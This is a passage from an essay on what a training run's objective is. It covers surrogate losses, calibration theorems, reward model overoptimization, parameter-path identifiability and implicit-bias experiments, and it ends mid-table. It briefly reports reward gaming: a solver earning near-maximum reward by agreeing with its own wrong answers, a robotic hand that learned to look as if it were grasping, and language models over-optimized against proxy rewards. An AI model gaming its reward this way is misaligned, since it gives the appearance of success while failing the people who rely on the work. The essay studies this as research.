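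When the proposer no longer saw the unsolved statements and was rewarded only for the solver's success rate, the advantage disappeared. It still produced many difficult problems, but they didn't help with the 3,323. Freezing the proposer kept some of the advantage until the solver had learned most of what it could from the proposer's problems. Adding a reward for clear and relevant problems raised the projected final share from 65.5% to 67.1%, only slightly more than the 1.1-point variation in the fits. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from tying the moving objective to the fixed one.

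Some other systems also have a fixed reference point. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes SPIN, in which a model trains against its own previous version but provably converges to the distribution of a fixed dataset. In *Cooper*, the reward model changes, but the reference answers and the rule-based checker don't. By contrast, when Pu and colleagues removed the filter and rewarded the solver for agreement and the proposer for claimed answers that the solver failed to match, nothing in the loop depended on what the programs actually printed. The researchers still wanted correct predictions, but training could not have been following that as a slower objective.

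## The view that the objective is what the practitioners want

Pu and colleagues wanted correct predictions, but their solver earned close to the maximum reward by agreeing with its own wrong answers. On the fourth view, correct predictions were the objective, and the reward was a poor means of getting them.

The case for this view rests on how practitioners treat loss functions. They choose a loss because they expect it to produce a good model, adjust it if the model disappoints them, and replace it if adjusting doesn't help. They also use held-out data to decide when to stop training. They would reject a model that made useless predictions, even if its loss was low.

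### Why classifiers train on a stand-in

Suppose the designers of an image classifier want accuracy, the share of photographs it labels correctly. Gradient descent can't train on accuracy directly. A small change to a parameter changes the classifier's probabilities a little, but accuracy changes only when some photograph's most likely label changes, so the gradient of accuracy is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction to move in. Designers use cross-entropy instead because it falls smoothly as the probability of the correct label rises. A loss that stands in for something else is called a surrogate loss. *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2014) describes minimizing the surrogate as "computationally convenient" and a low error rate as "the ultimate goal".

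The two can disagree. Here are two classifiers that each choose between "cat" and "dog" for the same three photographs:

| Probabilities given to the correct answers | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 | 100% | 0.673 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.40 | 67% | 0.312 |

The second classifier has less than half the loss, because its confidence on two photographs outweighs its mistake on the third.

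### What the stand-in guarantees

In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) worked out when minimizing a surrogate loss also minimizes the error rate, for two-class classifiers that choose a class by the sign of a score. They call a loss classification-calibrated if, whenever one class is more likely than the other for a given input, the best score with the wrong sign has a higher expected loss than the best score overall. For example, if 70% of the photographs that look a certain way show cats, the expected cross-entropy is lowest, at 0.611, when the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.7. If that probability had to be 0.5 or less, the lowest possible value would be 0.693.

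Let E be a classifier's error rate and L its expected surrogate loss, and let E* and L* be the lowest values that any classifier could reach. The theorem says that

ψ(E − E*) ≤ L − L*,

where ψ is a function that depends only on the choice of loss. For a calibrated loss, ψ is zero only at zero, so the error rate must approach its minimum as the loss approaches its own. A convex loss is calibrated exactly when it has a well-defined, negative slope at a margin of zero, and cross-entropy passes this test.

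The guarantee is weak far from the minimum. For cross-entropy, ψ(θ) is about θ²/2 when θ is small, so a loss within 0.005 of the minimum guarantees an error rate within about 10 percentage points of the best possible. Guaranteeing 1 point requires a loss within 0.00005. Neither classifier in the table is near the minimum, so the one with the lower loss can make more mistakes without contradicting the theorem.

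The theorem also assumes that the model can be any function and that L is the average over the whole population. Bartlett and colleagues make these assumptions to isolate the error that comes from using a surrogate, but neither holds in real training.

An example from Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, shows what can go wrong when the model is restricted. Each input is a single number x, and the classifier's score is wx + b:

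| x | Correct class | Share of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Positive | 5% |
| −0.05 | Negative | 45% |
| 0.05 | Positive | 45% |
| 1 | Negative | 5% |

With b = 0, any positive w gets 90% of the examples right. But cross-entropy is lowest at b = 0 and w ≈ −1.2, which gets 90% of them wrong. The examples at −1 and 1 are 20 times as far from zero as the others, so changing w changes their scores 20 times as much, and getting them right reduces the loss by more than getting the other 90% right. Ben-David and colleagues prove that every convex loss has cases like this for linear classifiers. More data wouldn't help, because the problem is present in the population. A more flexible model could get all four positions right, but no network of fixed size can compute every function.

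Training on finite data causes a separate problem, since a low loss on the training examples doesn't guarantee a low loss on new ones. Even on new examples, loss and error can move in opposite directions, as they did for the deep network Soudry and colleagues trained.

Theorists have since tried to fill these gaps. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) proves bounds for particular classes of model, such as neural networks, that hold even when the loss is above its minimum. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) develops such bounds more generally. These bounds can't rule out Ben-David's example, because they include a term for how poorly the class of models suits the data, and that term is large in that example. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (2025) instead starts from the metric that people care about and constructs a surrogate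 to suit it.

All this research treats the loss as a means to an end, as the fourth view says. Minimizing a surrogate can even serve that end better than directly minimizing the quantity practitioners care about. Bartlett and colleagues point out that some models are so flexible that minimizing the number of training errors gives no guarantee about new data, while minimizing a suitable surrogate does give one.

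### Rewards that stand in for preferences

With language models, the loss is further from what people want. In pre-training, halving the probability of a correct token adds 0.69 to the loss, whether the token is the dose of a drug or a choice between "big" and "large". Users care far more about the dose, so models with equal loss can differ in usefulness.

Developers therefore often continue training with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score new answers. The 2026 statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says the learned reward "is not the ultimate object of interest" but a surrogate for an underlying utility.

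Optimizing a surrogate objective too hard can worsen performance on the real one. To measure this without paying for huge numbers of human judgments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against the proxies, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

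With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed the formula

d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, the gain would peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and be gone by d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score for a given d but not the gold score, so it worked like early stopping, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

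Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping. Random error in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy score would also be a gain in the gold score, and the gold score would never go down.

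*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4 was the judge, and correcting for length didn't remove the pattern. Retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons should help. Gao and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds with a new proxy each time adds βd log k to the final gold score. But the average gain Hong and colleagues highlighted from retraining their reward model was small.

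Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much more comparison data would help. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then found the best n for each proxy on 128 new prompts. The peak gain in gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, 500 times as much data would multiply the gain by only 1.4. (For the smallest proxies, log M fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.)

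Their theory explains the slow growth. M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers, and the best of m draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. The theory also limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations, where K is the KL divergence from the original model. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization adds little and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

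Gao's and Aouad's studies both use models as judges, so neither measures how far the optimized answers differ from what people want. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises developers to check the final system against new human judgments, even if its reward is high.

### What providers have to write down

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, and Annex IV of the Act says this must include "what the system is designed to optimise for". Annex IV lists the intended purpose and the suitability of the performance metrics separately, which suggests that the phrase means something narrower than the purpose. But "designed to" refers to what the designers were trying to do, so a provider could reasonably name either the loss function or what the designers wanted.

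The Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose models, includes a sample answer about the training objective that gives a loss function for one stage and a purpose for another. For pre-training, it names the cross-entropy loss on the next word. For the later stage, which uses a dataset of human preferences, it says the purpose is "to align the model with human values" and make it more useful. A regulator can learn from this what the developers hoped the later stage would do, but not which function the updates followed or how the developers checked that the function matched their purpose. Regulators see this part of the form only if they request it.

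### Can a want be the objective of a training run?

Suppose two teams run identical code on identical data with the same random seed. One wants a helpful assistant, and the other wants a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking. They get the same network, because each update is computed from the loss regardless of what the team wants. If the objective were what the team wants, the two runs would have different objectives even though every training step was the same.

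A defender can reply that what practitioners want influences training from outside the run. If a team trains twenty models and releases the one that users like best, users' preferences have determined which network is released, even if no gradient depended on them. This describes development as a whole well, but it only identifies the team's objective and leaves open what the objective of each run is.

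Over-optimization makes the problem worse for defenders of this view. When training continues past the point where the model best satisfies human preference, the updates still consistently favour a higher proxy score. If human preference were the objective of the run, these updates would be failed attempts to satisfy it, but they are too consistent to be random mistakes. We need the proxy to predict the next update, though we still need the preference to explain why someone eventually stops the run.

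Another objection is that wants are vague and people often have several. Gao and colleagues note that human labels can differ from what the labellers intend, and cite a robotic hand that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. The objective could then be what the labellers chose, what they meant to choose, or what the company hoped to sell.

Vagueness in what practitioners want isn't by itself a serious problem for this view. Everyone involved could see that the robotic hand had failed, even if nobody could have written down a formula for grasping. People often know what they want well enough to reject a bad loss without being able to write a perfect one, which is one reason they need surrogates.

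Cases where practitioners want different things are harder to deal with. Suppose two doctors share a network that estimates the probability of a disease. One thinks a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so she orders further tests whenever the probability is above 5%. The other thinks it is 4 times as bad and uses a threshold of 20%. They disagree about whether to test a patient at 10%, but they can use the same trained network because each applies her own threshold to its probabilities. Both want the training run to produce accurate probabilities, and expected cross-entropy is lowest when the probabilities are accurate. The stated loss therefore describes their shared objective better here than either doctor's own goal does.

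The view also makes outer alignment true by definition, because if the training objective is what the designers want, the two can't differ. A defender can restate the problem as whether the loss serves what the designers want, but still needs a name for the function that the updates follow.

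## Can the path of the parameters reveal the objective?

Knowing everything a training process does to its parameters, from every possible starting point, isn't enough to identify a single function as the objective. For example, suppose a process has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, which decay exponentially towards zero at rates 1 and 4. A run starting at (1, 1) then reaches (e^(−t), e^(−4t)) at time t.

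This is gradient flow on w₁²/2 + 2w₂², whose slopes are w₁ and 4w₂. The contours of this function are ovals, so we can call it the oval bowl. The same motion is steepest descent on the round bowl, (w₁² + w₂²)/2, if we measure distance differently. Suppose the squared length of a step that changes w₁ by a and w₂ by b is a² + b²/4 instead of a² + b². A change in w₂ is now half as long as before. At (1, 1) the round bowl slopes equally in both directions, so the best step of a given length moves w₂ four times as far as w₁.

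| (w₁, w₂) | Oval bowl | Round bowl |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the start of the run | 2.5 | 1 |
| (0.61, 0.14), the same run at t = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0.8) | 1.28 | 0.32 |

Both functions fall along every path and are lowest at (0, 0), but they rank other points differently. The oval bowl is lower at (1, 0) than at (0, 0.8), while the round bowl is higher there. Finite steps don't help us choose between them, because with a learning rate of η both descriptions multiply w₂ by 1 − 4η at each step. The function (w₁² + cw₂²)/2 gives the same paths for any positive c, if the squared length of a step (a, b) is a² + cb²/4. When c is tiny, the function hardly depends on w₂.

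The same thing happens in physical systems. *On Lyapunov functions and gradient flow structures in linear consensus systems* (Mangesius and Delvenne, 2015) studies networks in which each node moves towards its neighbours' values, like the voltages of capacitors connected by resistors. Under ordinary distance, the voltages follow steepest descent on half the sum of squared differences between neighbours. Under another measure of distance, they follow steepest descent on half the sum of squared deviations from the average. For three identical capacitors in a row, both functions equal 1 at voltages of 1, 0 and −1, but at voltages of 0.5, −1 and 0.5 the first equals 2.25 and the second equals 0.75. Both functions have a physical meaning. In suitable units, the second is the energy available to the circuit, and the first is half the rate at which the resistors turn that energy into heat.

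### Measuring distance between parameter settings

A Riemannian metric assigns each tiny step a length that can depend on the step's direction and location. For example, a hiker who measures distance by effort would treat a metre of swamp as longer than a metre of road. Steepest descent takes the step that lowers the function most among all steps of the same small length. These steps end on a circle around the starting point under ordinary distance, but on an ellipse under another metric. Changing the metric therefore usually changes the direction of steepest descent.

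*On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a mountaineer who plans the steepest route by drawing a line at right angles to the contours on a map. If her copy of the map is slanted, the route she draws still leads to the summit, but it isn't the steepest one on the real mountain. Ordinary distance settles which map of a mountain is right, but there is no such obvious standard for the parameters of a brain or a neural network.

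In one of their examples, the cost is (x − 1)² and x starts at 2. Gradient flow on x brings it to 1.61 by t = 0.25. If we run gradient flow on √x instead, x reaches 1.07 in the same time. For the same reason, training u₁ and u₂ instead of w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂² led to a different solution in the earlier example. The loss stayed the same, but the change of parameters made small w's move slowly.

A cost function therefore determines a path only together with a metric, and many metrics are possible. Surace and colleagues point out that a metric on n parameters consists of n(n + 1)/2 separate functions, which is 3 for two parameters and about 500 billion for a million.

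Surace and colleagues are concerned with theories in which the brain descends some cost function. For example, a 2007 theory predicted how a neuron adjusts two numbers that control its response, using ordinary distance as the metric. A 2013 theory used the same cost function with a metric based on how much the neuron's output distribution changes, and predicted different movements. In another case, data on synapses were consistent with ordinary distance, but Surace and colleagues doubt there were enough data to rule out a metric based on the energy a synapse uses to change. They recommend choosing the metric beforehand, from a principle such as energy use, and then testing it. Otherwise a theorist can adjust the metric until almost any observed path fits.

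### Almost any improvement is steepest descent

*Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) proves that whenever an update moves the parameters in a direction that lowers a loss, some metric makes that the direction of steepest descent. The proof constructs such a metric from the update and the gradient, and shows what form every other suitable metric must take.

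The inward spiral from earlier, with velocities −x − y and x − y, shows how the construction works. The spiral fails the symmetry test for gradients, but ½(x² + y²) falls all along it. At (1, 0), the ordinary steepest direction is (−1, 0), while the spiral moves along (−1, 1). Both steps lower the function at the same rate. Suppose a different metric gives a step (a, b) the squared length 2a² + 2ab + b². The step (−1, 0) then has squared length 2 and the step (−1, 1) has squared length 1, so the spiral's step lowers the function at the same rate with a shorter length. No other direction lowers it faster for its length, so the spiral follows the steepest direction under this metric. At other points, the metric has to rotate along with the spiral. Temporal-difference learning on the circle of states becomes steepest descent in the same way.

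The proof covers updates in continuous time. For updates in discrete steps, it requires the steps to be small unless the loss is convex. For random updates, it covers the average update. Shoji and colleagues allow for temporary increases in the loss by replacing it with its average over a window of time. For instance, if the loss goes 5, 6, 4, 5, 3, the averages of neighbouring pairs fall steadily from 5.5 to 5, 4.5 and 4. But the averaged loss depends on where the learning rule will take the parameters next, so a different rule would give a different function.

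It is only a conjecture that every sequence of updates with an overall improvement is steepest descent for some loss and metric. The proven cases do not clearly include ordinary network training with large steps, where the loss often rises from one step to the next.

The proof of this result works for any function that falls during training, so it supports the stated loss as the objective no more than it supports any other such function. For example, if a sign error in the code makes training raise the stated loss at every step, the run is still steepest descent on minus the loss.

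In *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux had earlier given a broader version of the theorem for continuous motion. Under technical conditions, if a function falls wherever the system is moving, the velocity equals a matrix times the function's gradient. Their matrix doesn't have to be symmetric, so it doesn't always correspond to a metric. This makes the spiral much simpler to describe, because a single matrix that combines a pull with a rotation works at every point. But the matrix isn't unique either.

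### Where the freedom ends

Under any metric, steepest descent on a fixed function keeps lowering that function until the process stops. A process that leaves its starting point and later returns to it therefore cannot be steepest descent on a fixed function, whatever the metric. This excludes both the circling parameters of the xy game and the distilled student that cycles forever.

Shoji and colleagues extend their result to losses that change over time by treating time as an extra parameter. Even parameters that move in a circle then count as following steepest descent. They return to the same position but never at the same time, so the function −t decreases throughout. Nobody would call −t the objective of the game, and the same construction works for every process.

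When an optimizer has memory, such as momentum, a parameter can roll through a minimum, slow down and roll back over the same values while training is still making progress. McLachlan and colleagues give the example of a particle moving with friction, whose height on the landscape can rise but whose total energy never does. A training process has therefore returned to an earlier state only if the optimizer's stored quantities have returned to their earlier values along with the parameters.

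Resting points also limit the choice of function. If a parameter x moves with velocity −x, then x⁴ falls along every path, but Surace and colleagues show that steepest descent on x⁴ would require a step at x = 0 to have zero length, which no metric allows. For the spiral, no smooth function works if the metric must also vary smoothly through the resting point. Near a resting point, steepest descent reduces to separate shrinking or growing motions along fixed directions, which can't combine to produce endless turning.

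The remaining functions must all be flat wherever the process stops, and they must rank any two points on the same path in the same order, but they can differ in almost every other way. Suppose a landscape has two separate valleys and training always ends in the valley where it started. We could raise the floor of one valley above the floor of the other without changing any path, so the paths can't show which valley is lower.

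This also applies to the earlier model, where every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 is a perfect answer. Gradient flow stops at each of these points, so any function it descends must have the same value all along the line. Such a function can't represent the preference for (1, 2) over (5, 0), whatever the metric.

A function can also fit a finished run perfectly without predicting where training would go from another starting point. For example, if the run never visited the same parameters twice, the number of steps remaining fell by one at every step. We can extend this count to a function over all parameter settings in infinitely many ways and then build a metric to match, but we can only write the count down once the run is over.

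### The same problem with human preferences

Economists and AI researchers face a similar problem when they try to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward, which scores outcomes by how much she wants them, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. If we don't know the planner, any reward fits any behaviour. For example, a woman who always orders tea may like tea and choose well, or hate tea and choose as badly as possible.

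Watching her in more situations doesn't solve this. If we knew that she always chose optimally, we could work out her reward from enough varied situations, except for its scale, which doesn't affect her choices. But if we don't know how her choices differ from the optimal ones, we couldn't determine her reward even if we knew exactly what she would do in every situation.

The simplest explanation of the woman's behaviour may not be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description, and show that some absurd explanations are simple by this measure. In one, the woman has no preferences and her planner just produces her behaviour. In another, she is rewarded for doing exactly what she does. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little to the length, so simplicity hardly distinguishes what she wants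 from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with an informal argument, that any sensible account of a person's wants is longer than these absurd ones. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account would have to specify how much of each price was bias, and people don't agree on what counts as irrational. They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which observation alone can't supply.

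Critics can reply that a sensible account may be long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The absurd explanations contain the whole behaviour, so they can't be much shorter than its shortest description. If people work by planning towards rewards, the sensible account might be that description. The argument also seems to count against simplicity in physics, because a physicist could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, yet we still trust simplicity there.

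These replies weaken the conjecture more than they weaken the reversed explanation. The reversed explanation is only a few symbols longer than the original, and differences that small depend on the programming language. The comparison with physics is also limited, because although we can predict what the woman will order without separating her wants from her mistakes, we have to separate them to help her get what she wants.

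In training, the loss corresponds to the reward and the update rule to the planner. Subtracting the gradient of L gives the same updates as adding the gradient of −L. Requiring steps to have positive length excludes the reversed explanation, in which training ascends −L, but this assumes that training is descent. Studying training still has a great advantage over studying human behaviour, because we can read the code and change it.

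### Four ways to break the tie

Suppose one program computes the oval bowl and uses the same learning rate for both parameters. Another computes the round bowl and gives w₂ four times the learning rate of w₁. Separate rates are common, and Adam sets them automatically. The two programs produce identical runs. If the programmers then add a training example that contributes −w₂ to each function, w₂ settles at 0.25 with the oval bowl and at 1 with the round bowl.

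This is a reason to choose the function that training causally uses, meaning that the computer calculates its gradient and changing the function changes the updates. This criterion gives a clear answer for simple training code. But code can calculate a term that has no effect on average, like the k₁ version of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, and it can combine several functions into updates that follow none of them.

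Another approach is to choose the function that best predicts what happens under new conditions. This favours functions derived before the run over functions fitted to it afterwards. The penalty on minibatch gradients did well by this standard when Smith and colleagues used it to predict the best strength for an explicit penalty. But a function rarely predicts much on its own. In the framework of Vastola and colleagues, a learning rule depends on a loss, a metric, a drift that moves the parameters regardless of the loss, and the learner's beliefs about the loss. An error in one of these can hide an error in another until conditions change.

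Which bowl seems simpler depends on how we write the parameters, so simplicity is not a decisive reason to choose the oval one. The oval bowl seems simpler in terms of w₁ and w₂ because it needs only ordinary distance. But if we replace w₂ with v = w₂/2, the round bowl becomes w₁²/2 + 2v², and its metric becomes ordinary distance between values of w₁ and v. The oval bowl then needs a special metric. We could use the parameters as the program stores them, but programmers often choose those for convenience.

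Finally, we could define the objective as the function that explains why someone set up the process. Vastola and colleagues call the loss on test data the true target of optimization and the training loss a proxy for it, although ordinary updates don't use the test data. This standard explains why people change or stop a run, but it can't distinguish two teams that run the same code for different reasons.

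| Standard | View it favours | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Causal use | The objective is the stated loss | Games and temporal-difference learning, where the no-objective view does better |
| Prediction at new learning rates or minibatch sizes | The objective is an unstated loss | Large steps, where the stated loss with a limit on curvature does better |
| Prediction across many random starting points | The target is a probability distribution | Runs with a known start and order of data |
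| Prediction after a known change to the data | The objective is the stated loss | Code whose average update follows a different function |
| Simplicity | The objective is the stated loss, for plain gradient descent | Updates that cycle, where the no-objective view does better |
| Explaining why people set up the process | The objective is what practitioners want | People with different aims who all need accurate probabilities |

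The standards can give different answers even for a single run. In the federated example with two clients, the computers calculate the gradients of the clients' separate losses. A weighted sum of these losses roughly predicts where training settles, while the designers wanted the minimum of the equal average. An engineer needs the weighted sum to predict where training will end and the equal average to recognize that the result is wrong.

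## How much the unstated part of training matters: experiments

Experiments can measure how much the unstated parts of training change the finished network, even if we can't identify a single objective from the path of the parameters. Researchers have replaced minibatch noise with explicit terms in the loss, picked parameters at random instead of using gradients, and compared language models that reached similar losses in different ways.

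### Replacing minibatch noise

Around 2020, many researchers thought that neural networks generalized well because of the noise in SGD. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested this idea in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. SGD with minibatches of 128 reached 95.70% accuracy on held-out images. They then computed every gradient on all 50,000 training images and changed the procedure in stages.

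| Full-batch training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same settings as SGD, 300 steps | 75.42% |
| 3,000 steps and a gentler learning rate schedule | 87.36% |
| Also capping the length of the gradient | 93.85% |
| Also penalizing minibatch gradients and doubling the learning rate | 95.54% |
| The same, with the penalty computed on groups of 32 images instead of 128 | 95.68% |

The penalty is the extra term in the modified loss for SGD, computed on fixed groups of images. Adding simple random noise to the full gradient worked much less well, reaching at most 79.25% accuracy. Adding the penalty to SGD, which already has it implicitly, made little difference (95.81%). This fits the idea that the penalty supplied something full-batch training lacked.

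Most of the accuracy gap closed before the penalty was added. In 300 epochs, SGD makes 117,000 updates, while full-batch training makes only 300. Training for longer and capping the gradient brought the full-batch training loss to about SGD's level and recovered 18 of the 20 missing percentage points. Full-batch training had therefore done badly largely because it had failed to minimize the stated loss. The last stages added less than 2 points, but they cut the error rate by almost a third, from 6.15% to 4.32%.

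The experiment shows that an implicit bias can be written into the stated loss, at least well enough to match SGD's accuracy. The resulting loss function is unusual, because it depends on how the images are grouped and on the current learning rate. The penalty was also stronger than SGD's implicit one, because the learning rate peaked at 0.8, compared with 0.1 for SGD, and the groups were smaller. SGD's accuracy therefore may not have come from exactly this penalty.

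These runs still used random crops and flips of the training images. To remove this randomness too, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of each image before training and kept them fixed. The full-batch method then reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same copies.

They suspect that SGD looks special partly because researchers have spent years tuning networks for it. One of their results supports this. Without altered images, their full-batch method reached 89.17% accuracy and SGD with its usual settings reached 84.32%, but retuning raised SGD to 90.07%. That gain of 5.75 points was larger than the penalty's effect in the main experiment.

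### Picking parameters at random

Geiping's full-batch runs still followed gradients, so they can't show whether gradient descent itself favours networks that generalize. A method called guess-and-check can test this. It draws the random networks that Mingard and colleagues only approximated, and stops when one labels every training example correctly. If guessed networks do better than chance on new examples, their success must come from the architecture and the distribution from which the parameters were drawn. If SGD does better still with the same architecture and data, the improvement must come from how it chooses parameters.

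Guess-and-check is only practical with very little data. Random guessing labels all of 16 images from two classes correctly on average once in 65,536 attempts, and all of 32 images once in about 4.3 billion.

In 2023, Chiang, Ni and colleagues used this method to argue for the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up much more space than those that don't. Like Mingard and colleagues, they concluded that SGD adds little bias. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) and found a problem with it. They produced 2,000 small networks with each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

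| Starting weights | SGD | Guess-and-check |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −1 and 1, as in the 2023 study | 83.6% | 82.8% |
| Standard initialization | 96.3% | About the same as above |

The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change the labels these networks predict. It does affect SGD, because large starting weights give large outputs. Once the network labels every training image correctly, those large outputs make the loss and its gradient tiny, and learning almost stops. The 2023 study had in effect compared guessed networks with SGD runs that had stopped too early.

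Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fit the data. Test accuracy improved in almost every case, so SGD must do more than find a fit.

But some of SGD's advantage may come from the stated loss. Guess-and-check only tests whether the labels are right, while SGD keeps lowering the cross-entropy, which rewards larger margins. The experiment therefore removes the loss along with the optimizer. The loss can't be the whole explanation, though, because scaling up the weights of any guessed network could bring its loss close to zero.

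Wider networks did better when trained with SGD but hardly better when guessed, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made guessed networks worse and made SGD-trained networks either worse or no different, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks often do better with more data.

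### Where the architecture's preference comes from

The guessed networks were still more than 30 points above chance. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on untrained networks with random weights. Networks with ReLU activations almost always computed simple, smoothly varying functions, whatever the network's depth or weight size. With tanh or sine activations, the functions became much more complex as depth or weight size increased. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for simple functions. Gradient descent could train this network, but they call it "practically useless". Gradient descent alone therefore does not make every architecture generalize.

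Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a related result about ReLU networks chosen uniformly at random from those that fit the data. If a small network can explain the data, there are many ways to build nearly the same function into a large one, and these take up a large share of the parameter space. For a large network of width W and depth D, a small one of width w and depth d, and n examples, the error rate is at most about

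wdWD/n,

ignoring constants and logarithms. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 2, the numerator is 200,000, although the large network has about 9 million parameters. Earlier proofs for deep networks required weights from a discrete set. The new proof allows continuous weights and some wrong labels, but it gives only an upper limit on the error and doesn't show that random choice matches SGD.

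In a simpler model, random choice can be either useless or perfect. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) study how to recover a low-rank matrix, one whose rows are combinations of a few patterns, from a limited number of measurements. The model represents this matrix as a product of weight matrices, whose size sets the model's width and whose number sets its depth.

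As the width grows, the entries of a random product become more like independent random numbers, so a guess that fits the measurements is no more accurate on the rest of the matrix than one that doesn't. As the depth grows, a random product gets closer to rank one, so if the true matrix also has rank one, almost every guess that fits the measurements is close to correct. In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, gradient descent did well at every width and depth tested with linear and tanh activations.

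The width result doesn't cover ReLU networks, and the depth result covers only linear models. The width result is consistent with Madhow and Wang, whose error bound also grows with W and so guarantees nothing for very wide networks when n is fixed.

These results complicate the view that training minimizes an unstated loss. Guess-and-check doesn't minimize anything, yet it still tends to produce simple functions. That part of the implicit bias comes from which functions the parameters represent most often, so we don't need an unstated loss to explain it.

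### More training data

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) extended the comparison to 600 images from ten classes, far too many for guess-and-check. It used networks whose weights are all 1 or −1, with about 76,000 to 152,000 parameters. A random walk flips a few weights at a time and favours combinations of training and test accuracy it has visited less often. The method calculates how many networks have each combination from the corrections needed to visit them all equally. Guess-and-check would very probably produce the test accuracy that is most common among networks with perfect training accuracy.

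The table gives the range of results for three architectures on handwritten digits and images of clothing, with both full-batch and minibatch training.

| Training images | Random networks | Gradient-trained networks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5–33.4% | 46.2–61.2% | 16.7–30.2 |
| 300 | 61.5–70.5% | 67.6–84.1% | 6.1–16.6 |
| 600 | 65.6–77.1% | 71.0–89.0% | 5.4–13.5 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the data grow. They think this can reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who used more data and found that typical networks with low training loss often did at least as well as networks trained with SGD.

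The trend is less clear than the conclusion suggests. All 12 gaps shrank between 30 and 300 images, but four of them grew again between 300 and 600. Gaps in points of accuracy can also be misleading when both methods are improving. For the basic architecture on digits, the relative advantage of gradient training grew. With 30 images, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as networks trained with full-batch gradients, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

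Training the binary weights also required a special method, which Pakman and colleagues ran with Adam at a single learning rate. Better tuning might widen the gap, as correcting the initialization did for Peleg and Hein. Mingard and colleagues found close agreement with 10,000 images, but they relied on an infinite-width approximation, so their result can't show where the trend leads for ordinary networks.

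### Language models with the same loss

Two language models with the same loss, even on new text, can differ in how useful they are for other tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using text from an artificial grammar for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They froze each model and trained a linear classifier to identify hidden grammatical symbols from the model's internal representations.

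| Model | Pre-training loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
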